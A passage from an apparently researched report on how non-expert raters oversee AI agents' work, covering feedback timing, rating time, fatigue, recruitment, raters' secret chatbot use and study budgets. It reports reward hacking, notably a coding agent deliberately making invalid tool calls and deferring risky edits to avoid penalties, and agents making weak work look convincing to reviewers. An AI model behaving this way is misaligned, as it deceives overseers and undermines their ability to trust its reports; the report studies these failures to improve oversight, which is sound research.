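| Model writing the document | No questions, coding tool only | Ordinary conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini and compares the choices with ordinary conversation, which did worse with Gemini than asking the user nothing. Compared with asking nothing, the choices improved results by 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and 4% for Claude. Some improvement is unsurprising, since a coding tool that asks no questions can only guess what the user wants.

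Almost all of the users were simulated by a language model that knew the intended requirements. On a test set, it chose the same answer as people 68% of the time, while people agreed with each other 72% of the time. One hired non-expert also worked through ten cases with GPT-5, and the scores rose as this person answered more questions. In one case, a tool for monitoring website speed, the non-expert accepted the recommended option for two of three questions. Such answers may reflect the model's recommendations more than the user's own preferences.

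Zhou and colleagues then used the replies to train a smaller model to ask better questions. The reward was:

user reward = −(number of "don't care" replies) / (number of replies)

If the user replies "don't care" to two questions out of ten, the reward is −0.2. The user needs no technical judgment to give this feedback, and the model gets it before any building starts. Another version added a reward from an "expert", a language model that compared the results with the intended requirements.

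| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.527 |
| User reward only | 0.536 |
| User and expert reward | 0.559 |

The gain from user feedback alone is therefore 0.009. It may be only 0.004, because an appendix gives the starting score as 0.532, which is also the average of the five section scores. The model trained on only two of the document's five sections. Both improved, but two of the other three got slightly worse. All five improved when GPT-5 handled the rest of the process.

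Results this small only weakly support the paper's conclusion that non-expert feedback is enough to improve a stronger model. The reward also has a loophole, because a model can avoid "don't care" replies by dropping dull but important subjects, such as backups, which a website owner needs even if they don't care about them. This may have contributed to the decline in the two sections that got worse, which covered business rules and matters such as performance and security, but the decline could also be chance.

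### Feedback before, during and after the run

What a non-expert can validly say depends on how far the work has got. The table applies this to the customer analysis.

| When | What the manager can judge | What the manager cannot judge | How training could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The purpose, the budget and what counts as a lost customer | Which technical choices will matter later | The agent asks only easy or appealing questions |
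| During | Whether the agent has misunderstood the business, and how to answer its questions | Whether a piece of code does what the agent reports | The agent avoids steps that might provoke an objection |
| After | Whether the customer list is plausible and the summary is useful | Whether the accuracy figure means anything | The agent makes weak work look convincing |

Feedback before the run can prevent serious misunderstandings, but it doesn't verify what the agent does later. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system could build on an early misunderstanding and become steadily more committed to the wrong goal.

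A user's ordinary replies during the run can serve as feedback, with no extra work for the user. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes turning 125,528 coding sessions into training data this way. Excluding the opening requests, another AI model labelled 76.6% of the replies neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. People rarely praise an agent that has done well. They tend to move on to the next request, which the researchers treat as a sign of approval. That is plausible for these users, who were senior software engineers, but the marketing manager may move on only because they didn't notice the circular label.

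Agents can also learn to avoid negative feedback without doing better work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding agent that Cursor trains on its users' reactions. The share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%. But the training originally ignored attempts with invalid tool calls, so the agent began making invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward, which a team without engineering expertise could not have done.

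Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. This is true for a website that visibly fails to load. But at the end of the customer analysis, the manager would receive a polished summary and the stated accuracy of 93%, which is the most misleading part of the work.

No published study appears to have trained an agent on non-experts' verdicts about long trajectories and then had experts judge the new agent. Such a study could train three copies of an agent, one on verdicts from unassisted managers, one on verdicts from assisted managers and one on verdicts from data scientists. Researchers could then use the share of sound analyses each copy produced, rather than the raters' accuracy, to calculate the gap recovered. The assistance, whether critiques or a debate, would especially need to correct the managers' consistent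 errors. Managers would also need to judge the trained agents' work, because a rise in false acceptance would show that an agent had learned to exploit what managers miss.

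## How much time do raters need, and what does fatigue do?

Teams need to know how long each manager's verdict takes, even if they only want to score the verdicts. Training an agent on them would require a great many. Published times range from under five minutes to about two hours per trajectory. The range is wide mainly because the studies gave people different tasks, and because some added up the time of several people.

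### Recorded times per trajectory

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025), which turned people's comments on agents into measures of quality, reports the shortest time. Five of the paper's authors read each agent's task, observations and actions as text, then wrote one comment on what the agent had done well or badly, which took them less than five minutes. But a reader can write a comment such as "the agent did not choose iPhone 14/15" after noticing a single fault, without looking for others or deciding whether the run was acceptable.

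Checking specific criticisms takes longer. Pisupati and colleagues had data scientists label AI critiques of agent trajectories, with an average of five critiques per trajectory. This took about 20 minutes for a customer-service trajectory and 30 for a data analysis. The data scientists did not have to look for errors in the steps the AI hadn't flagged, which would have been more work.

Pisupati and colleagues also write that annotators take about two hours over a trajectory from the software benchmark SWE-bench. They cite *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent records with labelled errors, but the two hours are not one person's reading time. The first annotator went through the steps in order, noting the type, evidence and impact of each error, and took 40 minutes on average. Four rounds of checking then took 20 minutes each:

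40 + 4 × 20 = 120 minutes

For GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer with tools such as web search, the first reading took 30 minutes and the total was 110 minutes. The checks changed little. In 30 SWE-bench trajectories, reviewers revised about 25 of 444 steps. The first 40 minutes apparently produced most of the final labels, although reviewers who see someone else's labels may be too ready to agree with them.

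Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours on all their labelling and checking, or about 47 minutes for each of the 1,019 trajectories they kept. That total covers about 4,300 readings, including those by the senior reviewers, so each reading took about 11 minutes on average.

The total time raters spend on a task is easily mistaken for the time each one spends. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting faults in groups of agents, gives 27.5 minutes per annotator for another data set. But three experts spent 84.3 person-hours labelling that data set's 184 trajectories, which is 27.5 minutes per trajectory for all three together, or about nine minutes each.

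| Study | What people did | Who did it | One person's time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Wrote one comment | The paper's authors | Under 5 minutes | The same |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Checked flagged errors | Experienced data scientists | 20 to 30 minutes | Mostly the same |
| *TRAIL* | Labelled errors step by step | Annotators, then machine-learning researchers | 30 to 40 minutes, then 20 per check | 110 to 120 minutes |
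| Sun and colleagues | Judged success or failure, with reasons | Computer science graduate students and senior reviewers | About 11 minutes | About 47 minutes |

Twenty minutes is a reasonable first guess for how long a manager needs to accept or reject a forty-step customer analysis. At that rate, judging ten runs would take each manager more than three hours. The people in the table all had relevant skills, so a pilot with real managers would give a better estimate.

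### Why a non-expert's time may differ

Skilled annotators can work quickly because they know where errors usually occur and what they can skip. A non-expert, such as a marketing manager, might take much longer because they have to look up a technical term before they can judge whether the agent used a method properly. They might also finish sooner, because nothing looks wrong to them and they can't think of anything else to check. A short rating time therefore doesn't show whether the rater is an expert.

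In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Getting a defect fixed also took time, so this difference doesn't show that more time would have exposed more defects. Programmers spent a larger share of their time without typing on the tasks where they resolved the defect (62% compared with 43%), which could mean that they were reading and thinking, as the researchers suggest, or waiting for the agent to make the correction.

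*LITMUS (RE)AGENT* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) timed four novices (undergraduates) and four experts (people with experience in language technology) as they predicted how well AI models would score at generating code in languages such as Hindi and Swahili. Participants answered up to five questions with ordinary chatbots and then up to five with the researchers' agent, which searches papers and fits statistical models.

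| Average time per question | Ordinary chatbots | The researchers' agent |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.9 minutes | 13.7 minutes |
| Experts | 10.7 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

The novices took more than twice as long with the agent, yet they rated it slightly higher for saving effort (4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.2). They may have felt obliged to read the extra evidence it gave. Four of the eight participants also complained that the agent was slow, but a slow agent should have delayed the experts too. Two experts left some questions unanswered for lack of time, so they may have been hurrying. The chatbots always came first, the two sets of questions differed, and nobody judged a trajectory, so the result only suggests that help can slow non-experts down.

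AI assistance can also make checking more effortful. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that it increased programmers' mental workload as they tried to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper's explanation is that they had to understand the code and also compare the AI's account with their own. Programmers who knew Java well read more efficiently without help, but there was no sign that assistance increased their workload any less than it did for others.

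A manager with a critique assistant similarly has to both read the critiques and judge the work. If a study gives assisted and unassisted managers the same ten minutes, the extra reading could hide the benefit of a useful assistant.

### What a time limit does to a study

A time limit can make a study more realistic, since few managers would spend two hours reviewing work they had delegated to an agent. But it also makes capable people miss errors they would otherwise find. The five-minute limit on Bowman and colleagues' reading task weakened raters in this way, as did Wen and colleagues' ten-minute limit for judging programs. In the last Magentic-UI study, a timer turned red after five minutes but people could continue, so the pressure was milder.

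Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested hurried reviewers on a much larger scale. They gave managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review up to five documents from their own field (job descriptions or budgets with planted errors). The 813 managers in the analysis read the same documents as others in their field, but the researchers randomly told them that the author was an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

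Managers in the AI-tool group caught 41% of the errors, and 70% of the problems they flagged were real. These figures exclude people who submitted no reviewed documents, about one in eight across the whole experiment. The managers were also poor at judging how well they had done. Wiles and colleagues rewarded them for requesting a second reviewer if they had caught less than half of the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught most of them. In the main comparison group, 58% made the right choice, not much better than chance.

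The description of the author made no significant difference overall. But among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, calling the author an AI employee instead of a tool lowered a combined score for errors caught and false alarms by about 16%. This group was much smaller, and companies that list agents differ from others in many ways. However, company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern.

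Because everyone had the same 20 minutes, the experiment doesn't show which errors the managers missed for lack of time and which they would have missed anyway. The managers also knew the kind of document they were reviewing, so their results show what hurried specialists miss in finished documents. Non-experts may miss quite different things in an agent's trajectory.

### Varying time and knowledge separately

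A study can separate the two causes by recruiting both managers and data scientists and randomly giving half of each group a ten-minute limit. The table shows invented results for the share of flawed runs that each group rejects.

| | Ten minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 30% | 40% |
| Data scientists | 45% | 90% |

Removing the ten-minute limit widens the gap between the data scientists and the managers from 15 to 50 percentage points. The extra time helps the data scientists by 45 points and the managers by only 10, so the managers are held back mostly by a lack of knowledge. With only the ten-minute results, the team might conclude that expertise makes little difference.

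The team could then give half the people in each cell an AI assistant. If the assistant helps managers who have ten minutes but not those with unlimited time, it is probably just saving them reading time. If it also helps managers with unlimited time, it is giving them something they could not work out themselves.

This design needs eight groups instead of two. Its most interesting result, the 35-point difference between the two benefits of extra time (45 − 10), has twice the margin of error of the average benefit, so measuring it as precisely would take four times as many people.

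A cheaper alternative is to ask each rater for a provisional verdict after five, ten and twenty minutes. But an early verdict may influence later ones, and people who know they have twenty minutes will read differently than if they had only five. Removing the time limit also does not ensure that raters stop hurrying, since they may leave as soon as they have a plausible answer.

### Vigilance and rare errors

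Psychologists call the loss of attention during long periods of monitoring the vigilance decrement. Early research on it concerned radar operators in the Second World War. Reviewing agents' work is similar in that raters may read a great deal of uneventful material before anything important appears, but no published study appears to have measured how people's accuracy in judging agent trajectories changes over a long session.

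The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest, with six short programming tasks in a row. Physical signs of alertness, measured with a smartwatch, declined during the session, though the researchers think people were just settling in. Two of the 36 participants had no usable result for the last task, and one of them had not interacted with it at all. Accuracy rose in the second half, after participants had seen their earlier results. They were about as likely to carry out extra checks as in the first half (91% compared with 92%), but they recognised the defect more often (54% compared with 31%). Practice and feedback seem to have outweighed any fatigue over these six short tasks, but they might not over a whole day of forty-step trajectories.

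Attention can also fall because the agent keeps succeeding. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This fits weak evidence from their experiment that after a visible failure makes people cautious, seeing the agent do a task correctly can undo that caution.

Raters may miss rare errors even if they never get tired. In signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, each run leaves the rater with some level of suspicion. Flawed runs are more suspicious on average, but some sound runs look worse than some flawed ones, so the rater needs a threshold for rejecting. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of run, centred on zero for sound runs, this threshold gives the most correct verdicts:

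threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d

Here p is the share of runs that are flawed, and d is how much more suspicious flawed runs are than other runs on average, in standard deviations. The best threshold rises as flaws become rarer. The table shows this when d is 2.

| Runs that are flawed | Flawed runs accepted | Sound runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | Under 0.1% |

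The rater is equally good at telling flawed runs from good ones in every row. So managers may look much more vigilant in a study where half of the runs are flawed than they would with an agent that fails one time in ten. The calculation treats approving a bad analysis and rejecting a good one as equally serious. If approving a bad one is nine times as serious, the best threshold for an agent that fails one time in ten is the same as in the first row. Telling managers how much harm a bad approval would do might therefore make them stricter, which would also lead them to reject more good analyses.

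Testing this with realistic error rates is slow. If one run in a hundred is flawed and each takes 20 minutes to review, a manager would work for about 33 hours, on average, to encounter one flawed run.

### Redoing the work instead of sampling it

People who oversee a large amount of work can save time by checking only part of it, but they may not think to do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most nevertheless started marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and some felt bored or tired. One participant said that the layout of the answers had brought back old habits from marking exams.

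Afterwards, they thought it would be better to concentrate on unusual answers, answers with no marks or full marks, or students about to fail. Two of the four groups designed a screen that didn't require an accept or reject decision for every answer, partly to discourage people from marking everything again. The workshops collected experiences and ideas, so they don't establish that sampling would catch more mistakes. But they suggest that having to label every step could lead raters to try to redo the agent's work.

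Sampling is also riskier within a trajectory than across student answers, because the steps depend on each other. For example, a manager may have to see both step six and step twelve to discover the circular label. A manager who reads ten of the forty steps at random has a 25% chance of seeing step six but only a 6% chance of seeing both. Sampling is therefore better for choosing which runs to review than for choosing which steps of a run to read.

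### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for fatigue is shorter sessions. Ten runs at 20 minutes each could fill four sessions of about 50 minutes. But some people drop out between sessions. Of the 1,261 managers who completed the registration survey for Wiles and colleagues, 857 (68%) did the main experiment about a week later. If the least motivated people leave, results from later sessions will make managers seem more careful than they are.

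Putting the runs in a different order for each rater stops fatigue from affecting some runs more than others, though it doesn't reduce fatigue. Wiles and colleagues used a Latin square, a set of orders in which each document comes equally often in each position. This takes raters no extra time. However, when one time limit covers the whole session, people may do badly on the last document because they are tired or because they have only two minutes left.

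A team can also include test runs with known verdicts at regular intervals. The early and late tests should be different runs of similar difficulty, and half of the raters should get them in the opposite order. If two runs in every ten are tests, they take up a fifth of the raters' time. Flawed test runs also make errors more common, which may keep raters more alert than they would be in ordinary work.

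Splitting a trajectory among several raters reduces each rater's reading, but it can hide errors that involve more than one part. If four managers read ten consecutive steps each, none of them sees both of the steps that make the analysis circular. The team could instead ask each manager to follow one question through the whole run, such as where the labels came from. But someone other than the experts would then have to know which questions to ask.

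Finally, the team can estimate fatigue by adding a term for each run's position in the session to the mixed-effects model, which predicts the log odds of a correct verdict:

effect of position = s × (position − 1)

The slope s is negative if raters get worse. With a slope of −0.1, a rater who has an 80% chance of being right about the first run would have a 62% chance by the tenth. This estimate is only valid if the order of runs varies between raters, because otherwise the later runs might just be harder. A single slope can also miss fatigue, because accuracy may rise with practice over the first few runs and then fall.

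The team should fit the model separately to flawed runs, because a tired rater who accepts everything will get all the sound ones right. That requires many raters, since each might see only three flawed runs in ten. If the team also lets the slope differ between assisted and unassisted raters, it can see whether assistance tires people sooner. A flat slope for the assisted group would be harder to interpret, because raters who have stopped checking and started copying the assistant will be as accurate as the assistant at the end of the session.

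## Whom should a study recruit, and what does it cost?

The team has to find out what its raters know before they judge any trajectories, because a job title isn't enough to establish that someone is a non-expert. Some marketing managers studied statistics, and others have worked with AI agents every day for a year.

### Establishing that a rater is a non-expert

Researchers usually start by asking screening questions about work and education. Virk and Liu used them on Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, to find business users without programming or data-science jobs. But *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) reports that participants tend to give misleading information to qualify for a study, so researchers shouldn't reveal which answers they want.

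A short skills test is harder to bluff through, though most published tests are designed to identify experts. *Do you really code?* (2021) tried 16 programming questions on 249 people, including programmers with verified skills, and recommended six of the questions, with time limits. Chatbots can now answer such questions, but this matters less when a study wants non-experts, because anyone who cheats will look like an expert and the team will exclude them. The greater risk is a data scientist who fails on purpose. This is harder to do if the team pays everyone the same for the test and doesn't say which score qualifies.

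The test must not teach people what to look for. If it includes a circular label, managers will already be thinking about circular labels when they start the first trajectory. A question about a different mistake, such as testing a model on its training data, would be safer.

Finally, raters should judge some runs without help, to confirm that they do clearly worse than experts. This check works better for a group than for one person, because someone who tosses a coin for five verdicts will get at least four right 19% of the time. A team that used so few runs to select individuals would wrongly exclude many non-experts.

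### Ability, training and familiarity with AI

Data scientists may judge an analysis better than managers because they read more carefully or have more practice reviewing work, and not only because they know more about predictive models. An assistant that explains predictive models would close only the part of the gap that comes from missing knowledge. The team should therefore separately measure participants' general reasoning, training in checking work and experience with AI. It could also recruit some lawyers or engineers, who may reason as well as data scientists but know little about predictive models.

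Research skill varied widely among the participants in *Confirmation bias*, and practice alone made Jain and colleagues' raters more accurate.

Familiarity with AI also affects who is willing to work without it. METR (2026) paid 57 experienced programmers to work on their own projects and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR concluded that the results did not reliably measure how much AI helps. A sandwiching study could lose its keenest AI users from the unassisted arm in the same way. If the team surveyed participants before assigning them to arms, it could at least tell who had left.

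### Where to find raters

Crowd platforms such as Prolific are quick and can filter people by occupation, but their workers may not agree with each other. In *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), 468 Prolific workers each scored about ten of 900 chatbot answers for how well the answers supported users' control over their own lives. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.32, compared with 0.58 between an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, and the human average.

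Some of this disagreement reflects differences in values rather than error. When Sturgeon and colleagues examined disagreements, they tended to side with the AI judge, and they suspect that workers lacked knowledge or spent too little time. The workers were judging single answers with a scoring guide. Agreement could easily be lower for forty-step trajectories, though asking a plain question with a correct answer might raise it.

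Averaging several raters helps:

reliability of an average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the correlation between any two of them. If alpha behaves like an ordinary correlation, the figure of 0.32 implies that r is about 0.2. The reliability is then 0.56 for the average of five raters and 0.83 for the average of twenty. Averaging removes only individual mistakes, so it doesn't help if all twenty managers miss the circular label.

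Managed contractors work for an annotation company that trains and supervises them. *TRACER* (2026), which simulates users in long conversations, used ten annotators with about a year's experience each, and a reviewer checked samples of their work. These contractors are reliable and easy to bring back for a second session. But after a year of labelling AI output, they no longer resemble a manager reviewing an agent's work for the first time.

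Students are easy to supervise in person, and their course of study gives a rough measure of what they know. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots, researchers hired 16 undergraduates, half law students and half with no legal background, to write requests for legal advice. A similar split between statistics and marketing students would suit the customer analysis, but few students have experience spending a marketing budget.

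Professionals from another field most closely resemble real users, but they are also the hardest to keep in a study. About a third of the managers who registered for the experiment by Wiles and colleagues did not complete it.

| Source of raters | Reliability | Dropout | Resemblance to the manager | Documented pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd platform | Mixed, needs checks | Easy to replace, but may bias the sample | Good if the team screens by job | $8 minimum, $12 recommended |
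| Managed contractors | High on trained tasks | Low | Poor | 50 RMB, about $7 |
| Students | Good under supervision | Low within a term | Fair | $7 in China, €13.52 to €18.30 in Europe |
| Professionals | Good if motivated | High over several sessions | Best | $50 to $150 for programmers |

The ratings for reliability and dropout are partly guesswork, because no published study appears to have compared all four groups on the same trajectories. The European pay comes from *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), in which students labelled documents. A team can also combine sources. *OpenCUA* (2025) used students, annotation companies and Prolific to record people doing computer tasks. But if all the managers come from one source and all the experts from another, differences between the sources could look like differences in expertise.

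Amazon's Mechanical Turk, long the best-known crowd platform, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026).

### Raters who secretly use AI

If a manager in the unassisted arm pastes the trajectory into a chatbot, the team is comparing two kinds of AI help. The table shows how this would affect the hypothetical study of 100 runs if raters who secretly use a chatbot score as well as assisted raters.

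| Unassisted raters who secretly use AI | Measured unassisted accuracy | Measured benefit of assistance | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10 points | 42% |
| 9% | 71% | 9 points | 39% |
| 30% | 73% | 7 points | 33% |
| 84% | 78% | 2 points | 10% |

The extreme case is realistic. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk for either copying questions and pasting in outside text or admitting they had used AI.

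*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* gives a similar figure for Prolific. Its keystroke records from 928 people, also from 2025, suggest that about 9% outsourced their answers despite measures to deter them. Those who did outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. The paper estimates that undetected cheating at this rate can shrink a measured effect by 10% and raise the number of participants a study needs by up to 30%.

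Some estimates of LLM use are higher. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text. That figure is an upper limit, since people also copy and paste for innocent reasons.

Lower estimates mostly concern AI agents that complete a whole survey by themselves. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of respondents who failed at least one of five tests for such agents ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. So did 2.4% of people who took the survey in person, which shows how often the tests flag real people. A Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies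 but about 16% from a thirteenth. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who only use a chatbot for help, which is the more likely problem with managers.

All these figures come from surveys. Reading a forty-step trajectory takes much more effort than answering a survey, so raters are probably more tempted to use a chatbot. Chatbot use is also harder to detect, because clicking "accept" leaves no typing to analyse. The team could ask for a written reason with every verdict, but a rater could still read a chatbot's opinion on a phone and put it in their own words.

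Simple measures to stop participants using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the share they flagged fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance. With copy and paste blocked on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of people still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Suspected AI users tended to take longer than other people, so fast completion was not a sign of AI use. Many researchers may not notice AI-generated answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online had seen AI-generated ones, rising to 60% among those with over five years' experience.

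Supervised sessions should work better. In an in-person pilot with 88 students, Xu and Malkin did not see some habits that were common online, such as visiting other websites during the survey. They also suggest screen recording and locked-down browsers, but didn't test either. No published study appears to have measured how much supervision reduces secret AI use. *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (2022) used a paid online screening survey followed by a video call. Video calls would let a team watch raters without bringing them to a laboratory. Both arms need the same supervision, because a difference in supervision could explain a difference in their results.

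A team could also add an arm in which managers may use any chatbot they like. Of 26 marketing and sales professionals in Virk and Liu's study, 18 already used tools such as ChatGPT to analyse data at least weekly. The extra arm would help test whether a specialised assistant is better for people like them than the chatbot they already have.

### Paying for careful verdicts

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI. Most described some form of base pay, and 47 combined it with a bonus, but few explained how the researchers chose the amounts.

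Paying a fixed sum per verdict, known as a piece rate, rewards speed. If a verdict pays $10 and should take half an hour, a manager who accepts the analysis after ten minutes earns the equivalent of $60 an hour. By default, Prolific pays everyone who completes a study the same amount, however long they take.

Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but people may work less hard, and it may attract slower workers. *Insurance and Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2025) studied both problems by letting data-entry workers choose between an hourly wage and a piece rate. Hourly pay is still safer for long and uneven material. Annotators for *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) needed 30 to 40 minutes to compare two peer reviews, so the researchers paid them for their time and limited them to six hours a day. On a platform with fixed rewards, a team could get a similar effect by paying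 for a two-hour session, however many runs the manager finishes.

A bonus for accuracy, meant to encourage care, can lead managers to defer to the assistant, because copying it earns more if it is right more often than they are. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a scheme that doubles the reward for independent effort on cases where human judgment is likely to add the most. To use it, researchers must know in advance which cases those are.

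Alternatively, a study could base the bonus on the average of two figures, the share of flawed runs rejected and the share of good runs accepted. A rater who accepts everything then scores 50%, even if most runs are good. The assisted raters in the hypothetical study would score about 71% and the unassisted raters about 60%. This removes the advantage of blind approval, but raters could still earn a higher bonus by copying a good assistant.

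There is little sign that bonuses improve oversight. They made no clear difference in the study *Confirmation bias*, and Virk and Liu's reviewers missed serious flaws even though they could earn a bonus. A bonus also gives people in the unassisted arm another reason to use AI secretly. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song are studying the economic causes of such cheating in a trial with about 3,000 people, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (2026), which is due to finish at the end of December 2026.

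Pay also affects who takes part. *Unlocking Insights into Prolific* found that the lowest wage people will accept is strongly related to their economic and social circumstances, so a study that pays little may recruit an unusual group. METR cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour between two studies and believes the cut contributed to its recruitment problems.

### A worked budget

Suppose the team has 60 trajectories and two arms, with five raters per trajectory in each arm, for a total of 600 verdicts. Data scientists working for Pisupati and colleagues took 30 minutes to check flagged errors in a data analysis. At that rate, the verdicts take 300 hours and cost $6,000 at $20 an hour. Three experts who each spend an hour on every trajectory need another 180 hours, which costs $18,000 at $100 an hour. The study then costs $24,000 in total.

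This leaves out several costs:

- **Platform fees.** Prolific's *What is your pricing?* gives a fee of one third of participants' pay for universities and nonprofits, and about 43% for companies. It applies to bonuses too.
- **Exclusions.** In *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024), researchers hid questions with clear answers among the real ones and removed 4 of 64 participants, or 6%. Adding the 9% who may use AI secretly gives 15%.
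- **Screening and a pilot.** If each rater judges ten runs, the study needs 60 people. If one in four qualifies, 240 people must take a five-minute test. A pilot a tenth the size of the main study needs 30 hours.
- **More expert time.** Two senior reviewers may have to settle disagreements, which affected a quarter of trajectories in the study by Sun and colleagues. The expert arm needs at least one more data scientist to judge every run.

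The table gives the cost at the original rates and at documented rates. Prolific cites research suggesting a minimum of about $16 an hour for half-hour studies, and METR's higher rate for programmers is $150 an hour.

| Item | Hours | At $20 and $100 | At $16 and $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert verdicts | 300 | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| Replacing excluded verdicts | 53 | $1,060 | $850 |
| Screening | 20 | $400 | $320 |
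| Pilot | 30 | $600 | $480 |
| Platform fee of one third | – | $2,690 | $2,150 |
| Expert panel | 180 | $18,000 | $27,000 |
| Settling disagreements | 30 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Expert arm | 60 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| **Total** | **673** | **$37,750** | **$49,100** |

At METR's lower rate of $50, the documented total falls to $22,100. Expert pay varies even more between countries. The two legal experts who worked on *LexPilot* earned $15 an hour. *MAADBench* uses $20 an hour to compare the cost of labelling agent records, which comes to $38 per record for one collection. That hourly rate is probably far too low for experienced data scientists in the United States.

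A study can also take more hours than planned. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a company recorded 850 long computer tasks and reviewed the recordings. This took 6,077.5 hours instead of the expected 1,960 because the recordings needed additional rounds of review. The budget also excludes the cost of researchers' time, software for displaying trajectories and supervision of the sessions.

Even the larger budget pays for a study with fairly low statistical power. Each arm has 300 verdicts from 30 people. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's verdicts, they give about as much information as 158 independent verdicts. If assistance raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the study would detect the benefit only about half the time. Doubling the number of raters would add about $10,000 at the original rates and raise that chance to just over 80%. This calculation ignores differences between trajectories,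 which additional raters can't average out. Each additional trajectory costs about $600, most of it for experts.

A study could spend less on experts by planting errors in the agents' work or using a reliable automatic test. Hiring less qualified experts to save money would be a mistake, because every other result depends on the experts' verdicts.

### AI models in place of non-experts

Using an AI model as the manager is much cheaper. The team can use a weak model, or restrict a strong one by hiding the code or limiting how much it can read. With no human judges to pay or tire out, the team can have either model judge thousands of trajectories and can repeat the experiment whenever it changes the assistant.

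This is a good way to find faults in the study itself, such as runs whose flaws are too obvious or confusing critiques from the assistant. Researchers can also control the assistant's errors exactly, for example by making it give bad advice one time in ten, and see whether a weaker judge still benefits.

But a model's weaknesses differ from a manager's. A weak model may be able to define a circular label but lose track of it over forty steps, while the manager can follow what the agent did but doesn't know the concept. Hiding the code from a strong model doesn't remove its knowledge of how such analyses go wrong. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but not one of the weaker AI judges, so people and models can respond differently to the same help.

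Some researchers have tried to imitate particular people instead. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot answers. They then gave a model up to eight of one person's earlier judgments and had it predict that person's next ones. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a model without information about the person. Explanations that annotators gave while watching replays of their own work helped most, while records of their clicks and reading often made the predictions worse. People who often disagreed with the majority were harder to imitate, and in a sandwiching study these people might include the only manager who notices the flaw.

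The annotators were also expressing preferences, so the results don't show that a model can imitate someone's ignorance of a technical subject. A team can test whether its model does so in the pilot, by comparing which runs the model and the managers get wrong. If both are right about 70 of 100 runs but their mistakes are unrelated, the model will get wrong only about nine of the 30 runs that the managers get wrong. The model would have the same score as the managers, but the team couldn't use it to predict which flaws the managers would miss.
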